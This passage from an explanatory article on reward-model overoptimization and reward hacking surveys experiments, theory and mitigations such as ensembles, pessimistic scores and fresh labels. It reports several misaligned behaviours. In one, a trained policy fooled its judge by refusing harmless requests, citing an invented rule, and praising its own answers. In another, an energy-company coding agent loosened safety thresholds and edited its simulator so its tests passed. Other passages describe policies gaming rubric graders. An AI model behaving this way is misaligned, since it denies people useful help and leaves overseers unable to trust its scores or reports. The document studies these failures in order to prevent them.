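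For best-of-N, where the divergence is about $\log N - 1$, the result suggests that the useful number of draws grows in proportion to the number of comparisons. But the theory predicts a ceiling, whereas Gao and colleagues measured a decline. The proxy in the proof is each response's average gold reward given the comparisons, and optimizing this average harder never lowers the expected gold reward. For gold reward to fall, the proxy must overrate some of the responses that optimization favors. According to a theoretical analysis in *Chasing the Tail* (2025), errors on the highest-scoring responses cause most of the loss in quality.

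### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the gold reward model and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. They took 1,000 prompts from LMArena, generated 600 responses to each, and paired them to make 300 comparisons per prompt. The training data ranged from 600 comparisons, which cover only two prompts, to 300,000.

They then scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and calculated the gold reward for best-of-N with $N$ up to 8,192. They recorded the peak gold reward for each proxy and fitted these peaks with $a + b f(M)$, using four choices of $f$. The table gives the share of variation ($R^2$) that each choice explains. In the noisy condition, random draws from the Bradley–Terry model changed about a third of the labels.

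| Proxy and labels | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, no noise | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noise | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noise | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, no noise (reweighted) | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The last row comes from reweighting the 8,192 responses by the exponential formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, instead of picking a single response. Best-of-N with the same proxy gave nearly the same fit (0.972).

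The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. Returns diminish very quickly. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ from 2.83 to 3.55, about a quarter. The gain can rise by more or less than a quarter, because the fitted formula also contains the constant $a$.

The choice between $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ is much less certain. For the smallest proxy, the two fits are practically equal without label noise (0.992 and 0.990), and $\log M$ fits slightly better with noise. Such close fits are expected over this range of data, because between 600 and 300,000 comparisons a plot of $\sqrt{\log M}$ against $\log M$ departs from a straight line by at most 4% of its total rise. For the two larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fits better by a statistically significant margin when the labels have no noise.

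The peaks are also a somewhat optimistic guide to practice. Aouad and colleagues found them using the gold reward on the test prompts, but a developer without a gold reward has to guess when to stop optimizing.

### What does the law say about structure?

In the theory, a comparison gives information only about the two responses compared. Taken literally, the theory predicts that the proxies would gain nothing on the test prompts, since none of them appeared in training. The proxies gained a good deal, which is possible only because the gold reward has regularities that carry over from one prompt to another. The theory represents this carry-over with a single number, $p$, which Aouad and colleagues call a stylized measure of how well the data generalize.

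The good fit is therefore weak evidence for the theory's explanation, because gradually learning a shared pattern could produce much the same curve. Suppose that, among the responses to a new prompt, the proxy and gold rewards are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, and the gold reward has standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of 8,192 responses by proxy reward then has a gold reward about $3.8\rho\sigma$ above average, and the measured curve describes how $\rho$ grows as the proxy sees more prompts. If a few regularities fully determined the gold reward and the proxy could represent them, $\rho$ would soon approach 1 and more data would stop helping. If the gold reward also depended on many minor considerations, $\rho$ would keep rising slowly.

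The measured gains look more like the second case, but a small proxy might learn even a simple reward slowly. The gold rewards also weren't normally distributed. For all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the scores had a longer tail on the low side than the high side, which leaves fewer exceptional responses for best-of-N to find.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes overoptimization to compressing high-dimensional human objectives into a simple score. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the true objective was already a single score, computed without noise by a network of the same type as the proxies, and the gold reward still fell. A hump-shaped curve is therefore not necessarily a sign that human values are complicated. The survey also counts a network's limited capacity as compression, which fits this result better, but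 that limit belongs to the proxy and would cause compression even if human values were simple.

### Networks as a stand-in for people

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy to imitate how human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture. This reproduces a gap between the proxy and its target, but a network can still compute the target. If people care about details that networks of every size miss, the gold reward misses them too. These experiments therefore can't show how much of this detail human preferences contain, or how much harm results from ignoring it.

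For the riddle about the sponge, for example, the answer with the highest proxy reward among 30,000 draws said that a pothole is a structural weakness that lets water in and damages vehicles. Its gold reward was 0.55, compared with 0.48 for "A sponge", so it counts as an improvement in the experiment, although most people would surely disagree.

Gao and colleagues mention two further limits. Labelers may choose responses that only appear to be what they want, and the gold model treats such choices as correct. Different reward models also tend to make similar mistakes. If the proxy and the gold model both overrate the same responses, the measured curve will look better than the real one.

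Studies that use human judgments are rarer and less detailed. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used best-of-N sampling, drawing up to 2,048 summaries and keeping the one that scored highest on one of three reward models or on ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. Optimizing ROUGE produced much worse summaries than optimizing the reward models, and quality declined much sooner. Human labelers found best-of-N and reinforcement learning about equally good at the same average reward, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' comparison of the methods.

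Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, ran the whole process with 10,000 pairs judged by people and repeated it with simulated labelers. Overoptimization occurred both with the human labels and with a simulator that combined 13 different labelers and reversed a quarter of the choices at random. A single GPT-4 prompt used as the labeler gave qualitatively different results for overoptimization, even though it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other (65% versus 66%). A gold model can thus match people's choices as well as another person would and still give the wrong curve, because it lacks human inconsistency.

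Lambert describes a compromise in which researchers split a set of preference data in half and train a reward model on each half. They optimize the policy against one model and measure its quality with the other. This detects errors that come from the particular comparisons in one half, but not errors that both models share, such as a preference for longer responses throughout the dataset.

### Rubrics as rewards

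Developers increasingly replace the single score with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. A language model checks which criteria a response meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight. Developers who use a rubric therefore assume that a few dozen yes-or-no features, added together, capture the quality of an answer to that prompt.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether this assumption holds under optimization. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak grader (GPT-4o mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) checking the criteria. They used a panel of three frontier models as the reference.

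With the weak grader, the training reward kept climbing while the panel's reward leveled off. Among the criteria that the grader newly marked as satisfied at each checkpoint, the share that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong grader, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 28%, and the HealthBench score rose until the end of training.

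But accurate grading didn't solve the problem. After medical training with the strong grader, the panel of three models preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts when it applied the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78% when it judged overall quality without a rubric. On a seven-point scale, answers gained 1.1 points in completeness but lost 0.9 in factual correctness, 1.1 in relevance and 2.9 in conciseness.

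These rubrics had about 26 criteria per prompt, and 90% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could be wrong, bloated or misleading. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that most remedies act during training and leave such gaps in the rubric. The panel also consists of language models, so its verdict without a rubric is not a human judgment.

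In these experiments the true reward was uncertain. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead added a known error to the reward. They increased a rubric score by 0.5 whenever a response had a particular irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. In six of eight runs, the total reward kept rising while the original score stalled or fell. The policy rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1 on HealthBench after training, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

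The turning point ranged from step 68 to step 478. It came earlier when the irrelevant feature tended to occur in good answers at the start of training, because training then reinforced both together. In the two runs without overoptimization, the policy probably produced the rewarded feature too rarely for training to reinforce it. A curve may therefore still be rising only because the policy has not yet started to exploit the flaw.

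### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, applied the gold-model design to generative reward models. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce gold scores, from 0 to 9, given by GPT-OSS-120B. Some judges gave a score immediately and others reasoned first.

All the policies trained with immediate judges overoptimized. Most eventually earned the maximum score from their own judge, while the gold score rose and then dropped sharply. Larger judges delayed the drop and raised the peak, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Neither a KL penalty nor giving the judge rubrics written by the gold model prevented overoptimization.

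Policies trained with 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges instead kept improving on the gold score. The judges' accuracy on fixed examples would not have predicted this. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold model, the 14-billion-parameter immediate judge with rubrics scored 89.7, while the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored only 85.9.

Liu and colleagues found that one of the most successful policies had learned to deceive the gold model by refusing harmless requests, citing an invented rule against them and adding a favorable assessment of its own answer. All of the more than 100 responses they inspected did this. The gold curve showed no overoptimization, although the answers were useless to the person asking. The same policy also beat Gemini 2.0 Flash on about 90% of creative writing prompts in a public benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1.

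The gold score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then climbed rapidly, which suggests that the policies discovered the strategy only after long exploration. A smooth curve fitted to the earlier steps would not have predicted the rapid climb. Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their formulas might break down once policies could manipulate the reward model.

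## Why can a small error in a reward model become a large failure?

Accuracy on held-out comparisons is an average, but optimization favors the responses that a reward model overrates. An error that hardly affects the average can therefore determine what the policy learns to do. This can happen in several ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Leaving out something people care about

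Suppose people care about ten goods, and their utility is $\ln x_1 + \ln x_2 + \dots + \ln x_{10}$. Each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before, and running out of any good is infinitely bad. The amounts can total at most 10, so the best outcome is one unit of each, with a utility of 0. The proxy reward adds up the first nine logarithms and ignores the tenth.

In the training data, the amounts vary independently around 0.8, which leaves some of the budget unused. If the logarithms of all ten amounts vary equally, the proxy explains 90% of the variance in utility. If the variation is also roughly normal, the proxy ranks about 90% of pairs correctly, a higher share than most reward models get right on human choices. A policy that optimizes the proxy will first spend the unused budget on the nine goods, then shift budget to them from the tenth.

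| Tenth good | Each other good | Proxy reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | −2.01 | −2.23 |
| 0.8 | 1.02 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 0.49 | −0.21 |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.86 | −1.44 |
| 0.01 | 1.11 | 0.94 | −3.67 |
| 0.000001 | 1.11 | 0.95 | −12.87 |

True utility rises and then falls, as in the measured overoptimization curves. The last step raises the proxy by less than 0.01 but lowers true utility by more than nine points.

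The 90% figure depends on the training data as well as the proxy. If the examples had used the whole budget and varied around equal shares, the proxy would have had almost no correlation with utility, because the other nine goods could get a larger combined share only if the tenth got a smaller one.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) make the fragility argument precise by proving a general version of this result. In their model, increasing any attribute of the world raises utility but uses more of a limited resource. The proxy is fixed and depends on only some of the attributes. If optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value.

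That may be harmless, and their main theorem specifies when it isn't. Optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided the omitted attributes can fall low enough, if and only if the feasible states above each level of utility form a compact set. Roughly, the condition is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or bad. Diminishing returns are a typical reason the condition holds.

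Changing the example shows how much these conditions matter. If utility were the sum of square roots instead of logarithms, running out of the tenth good would reduce utility by only 5% from its maximum. If the tenth good were a by-product of the other nine, reducing it would not increase the policy's reward.

This failure also requires the proxy to ignore the tenth good completely. If the proxy gave that good half its proper weight, the policy would leave 0.53 units of it and utility would be −0.18. Even a tenth of the proper weight would limit the loss to 1.36. For goods like these, the loss is proportional to the KL divergence between the true weights and the learned ones, each normalized to sum to one. It is infinite only when the proxy gives no weight to something that matters. A reward model with rough but positive weights on everything could therefore be much safer than one with perfect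 weights on a shorter list.

### Rare responses with large errors

A reward model can also fail on a few responses while scoring all the others perfectly. Suppose that ordinary responses have a true reward of 0 and a score of 0, but one response in a million has a true reward of −10 and a score of +10. The average error is only 0.00002. A dataset of 100,000 pairwise comparisons has an 18% chance of containing such a response, but a policy that maximizes the score always produces one, so its true reward is −10.

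A low average error offers some protection if the policy stays close to the data. If no response becomes more than $C$ times as likely as in the data, the reward model's average error on the policy's responses is at most $C$ times its average error on the data. Among policies within this limit, the one with the highest score then falls short of the best by at most $2C$ times the average error on the data. In the example, this bound is 0.004 points for $C = 100$, but 40 points for $C$ equal to a million, which is too large to offer any protection.

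The usual KL penalty can fail abruptly in such a case. With a penalty weight of $\beta = 1$, the best policy multiplies the bad response's probability by about 22,000 relative to the others and produces that response 2% of the time. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.5 raises the factor to about 485 million, and the policy then produces the bad response 99.8% of the time. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) treats overoptimization as a consequence of thin data coverage, which a KL penalty alone doesn't fix.

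In tasks with many steps, even a small error can cause a large failure. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyzes a proxy reward that is correct except that it gives some reward for an intermediate goal. Suppose each project takes 50 steps and finishing it is worth 100 points, an average of 2 points per step. If the proxy wrongly gives 5 points for every step spent at an intermediate stage, the policy scores highest by staying there and never finishing a project.

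A more accurate reward model can also improve a policy much more slowly than a less accurate one. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that such a pair exists for almost any two levels of accuracy. The slower model gives the policy's initial responses nearly equal scores, so the policy has little signal to learn from.

### When extreme errors are too common

How well a KL limit works depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. If the starting policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, policies can reach arbitrarily high average proxy rewards within any KL limit, however small. If the true reward is light-tailed, any improvement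 these policies make in true reward over the starting policy vanishes as the KL divergence approaches zero.

For example, suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. A policy could behave normally 99.5% of the time and otherwise give responses with errors above 1,000. Those errors average 2,000, so the proxy reward would rise by about 10 at a KL divergence of only 0.04. With errors above a million, the policy could get the same gain from five responses in a million, at a divergence of 0.00007. If the errors were instead normal with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.04 would allow a gain of less than 0.3, and a gain of 10 would require a divergence of at least 50.

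Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty makes the best policy's true reward grow without limit if the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. But independence is a strong assumption. It fails in the example with ten goods, where the error, $-\ln x_{10}$, grows as the tenth good runs out.

They then looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 responses written by a Llama model were approximately normal. For random strings, the shape of the distribution was less clear with the larger reward model, but still consistent with light tails. A search for high-scoring strings found one with a reward of 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3. Using that string 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The KL divergence would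 be 13, because the Llama model was so unlikely to produce the string.

Heavy-tailed error therefore doesn't seem to explain overoptimization in these models. Developers can also rule out the worst case by capping the reward. However, we can't tell from two models what future sources of reward will be like, and Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails in practice.

### How much information does a safe reward need?

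*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent that fully understands its environment and maximizes a proxy its designers chose beforehand. Both the proxy and the true reward depend only on the outcome the agent achieves.

Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold between two baselines. The first is a robot controlled by an untrained network, which falls over and does little good or harm. The second is a superintelligent robot that maximizes a random reward and may completely rearrange the world in pursuit of something arbitrary. They expect the second to be far worse than the first.

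To stay above the threshold $V$, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

$$\frac{1}{p}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(V \,\|\, v)$$

Here $v$ is slightly above the average true reward from maximizing a random reward, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(V\|v)$ is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no events with probabilities $V$ and $v$. Each outcome has an average chance that a capable agent could bring it about, and $p$ is the largest of these chances. Designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so the proxy has to identify good alternatives for roughly $1/p$ situations.

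With $V = 0.5$ and $v = 0.001$, the divergence is 4 bits. If $p$ is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, and therefore at least 4 million comparisons, since each provides at most one bit. This is feasible, since *WorldPM* used 15 million comparisons. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the proxy might need millions or billions of alternatives.

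The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the true reward is independent of what is attainable and that the rewards of different outcomes are independent of one another. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share a reward, but the groups' rewards must still be independent of one another.

The theorem assumes that preferences lack most of the structure a reward model could use, so it can't be evidence that they lack it. Suppose 20 yes-or-no features with fixed weights determine the rewards of a million groups. A learner that knows the features could estimate the 20 weights from modest data and calculate every group's reward. Some of the required information could also come from pretraining text instead of comparisons.

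Their example of an energy company is plausible even without the theorem. A coding agent is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and edits the simulator to keep passing the tests. Designers could correct this failure once they knew about it, but they can't list every possible failure beforehand.

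Marklund and colleagues also prove that a little information can be useful if optimization is limited. For any positive number of bits, some proxy, optimized at some level of pressure, does better than the best uninformed policy. This holds if there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and if policies that seem equally good without information sometimes turn out to differ in quality. The theorem doesn't provide a method for finding the right level of pressure.

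### Limiting optimization more precisely

A policy could avoid the omitted-attribute problem by not changing the omitted attributes. In the example with ten goods, keeping the tenth good at 0.8 achieves 99% of the possible gain in utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under this restriction, any increase in a suitable proxy increases utility by the same amount, but they admit that protecting a large and unknown set of attributes is difficult.

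Another approach is to replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$. This is the average of $(r - 1)^2$ over the old policy's responses, where $r$ is the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. In the heavy-tailed example, $\chi^2$ is about 25 whether the policy uses errors above a thousand or above a million, while the KL divergence falls toward zero.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses this measure to guarantee an improvement in the true reward. Suppose the proxy has a correlation of $\rho$ with the true reward over the starting policy's responses. With both in units of their standard deviations, the proxy equals $\rho$ times the true reward plus a remainder with variance $1-\rho^2$. Optimization can raise the average remainder by at most $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$, so

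$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}}{\rho}$$

At $\chi^2 = 1$, a proxy whose correlation with the true reward is $\rho = 0.95$ must rise by about 0.31 standard deviations to guarantee that the true reward improves, compared with 0.87 if $\rho = 0.5$. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), the corresponding penalty weight is the proxy's standard deviation times $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, so a less reliable proxy needs a stronger penalty.

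In simulated environments where policies are known to exploit the proxy, *Correlated Proxies* found that penalizing changes in the situations a policy reaches gave a higher true reward than penalizing changes in its actions. Chi-squared penalties also often did better than KL penalties. Developers still have to estimate the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, and for large changes to the policy, the guarantee may require a proxy gain that no policy can achieve.

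### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

Developers can also lower the scores of responses the reward model is uncertain about, for example by training several reward models and penalizing disagreement. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* used five models that differed only in their random seeds, and optimized either the lowest of the five scores or their average minus a multiple of their variance. With best-of-N, the final gold reward was about 30% higher than with a single model when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when a quarter of them were wrong. Neither method showed overoptimization at up to 12,500 draws.

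In reinforcement learning, the ensembles reduced overoptimization on their own and prevented it when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong to prevent it, and that penalty substantially lowered the final reward.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that these scores are special cases or approximations of one formula:

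$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

The average is over the possible values of the reward, such as the scores from an ensemble. If four models give a response 2 points and a fifth gives it −3, the mean is 1. The formula gives 0.78 with $\beta = 10$ and −1.42 with $\beta = 1$. As $\beta$ shrinks, the result approaches the lowest score, so a low score from one model can be enough to reject a response.

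Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained the same language model five times with different random seeds and made five reward models from each version. For summaries, the 25 reward models of the largest size averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet two models with different pretraining picked different summaries as the best of 16 more than half the time, and reinforcement learning increased the disagreement. Penalizing disagreement can't catch a mistake that all the models make.

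Ensembles whose members had different pretraining generalized better than ensembles whose members had the same pretraining, and both beat single models, but some failures remained in every case. Policies wrote overly long summaries when optimized for quality and overly short ones when optimized for factual accuracy. In the example with ten goods, if every member of an ensemble ignored the tenth good, the members would agree perfectly as it ran out.

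In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead penalize unfamiliar responses. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses, and subtract a penalty from the reward when it predicts them badly. The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's selected answers, first the best result over all values of N and then the result at N = 512. They trained the small network only on responses to GSM8K problems.

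| Test | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other tests, choosing the most familiar answer worked better than using the reward model at all. Favoring familiar answers protects against a bad reward model, but an unfamiliar answer can also be unusually good. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that adding a KL penalty to an already pessimistic reward made the policy worse, apparently because it ruled out good policies far from the starting point.

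### Fresh labels on the policy's own responses

Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes can correct errors that nobody anticipated. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* over four rounds, using a small policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In each round, the gold model labeled the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a new proxy reward model on these labels and optimized a policy against it.

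After one round of training, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds it stayed positive, and the gap between the proxy and gold rewards had narrowed. Keeping the comparisons from all rounds worked best. The gains mostly leveled off after three rounds, and every method still left a little overoptimization.

Restarting from the original policy in each round was more reliable than continuing from the latest one. When Wolf and colleagues continued from an overoptimized policy, it failed to recover even with a better reward model. So new labels may not fix a policy that has already changed too much.

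Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a similar conclusion in theory. People can keep increasing utility with incomplete proxies if they regularly update the proxy to cover the attributes that currently matter most, and if the policy changes slowly and wastes no resources. Without these conditions, the safest choice in their model is to turn the policy off immediately. People also have to notice what the proxy leaves out. In the experiment, a drop in the gold model's reward could always be measured, but a labeler may not see that a persuasive answer is wrong.

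### Does overoptimization show that preferences are complex?

Overoptimization can occur even when the true reward is very simple. In the one-in-a-million response example, the true reward depends on a single yes-or-no feature. Yu and colleagues prove, under strong assumptions, that ordinary best-of-N can fall further behind their pessimistic version as N grows, even when the true reward is linear. A falling gold reward, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment, is evidence of an error in the proxy rather than of complicated preferences.

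A low effective dimension doesn't guarantee safety either, since the example with ten goods has only ten dimensions. The harm depends on how important the neglected directions become under optimization and whether the policy can move along them. Suppose we add an eleventh good with a hundredth of the weight of each of the others. It accounts for about 0.001% of the variance in utility, and reducing it to a millionth of a unit lowers utility by only 0.14 points, so leaving it out would do little harm.

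But leaving out the eleventh good could be disastrous if the others were worthless without it, as in Arbital's example of a good life that nobody is conscious to enjoy. The two cases would look almost the same in data where the eleventh good is always plentiful. To tell them apart, we would need people to judge situations where that good is almost gone, even if such situations never come up in ordinary use.
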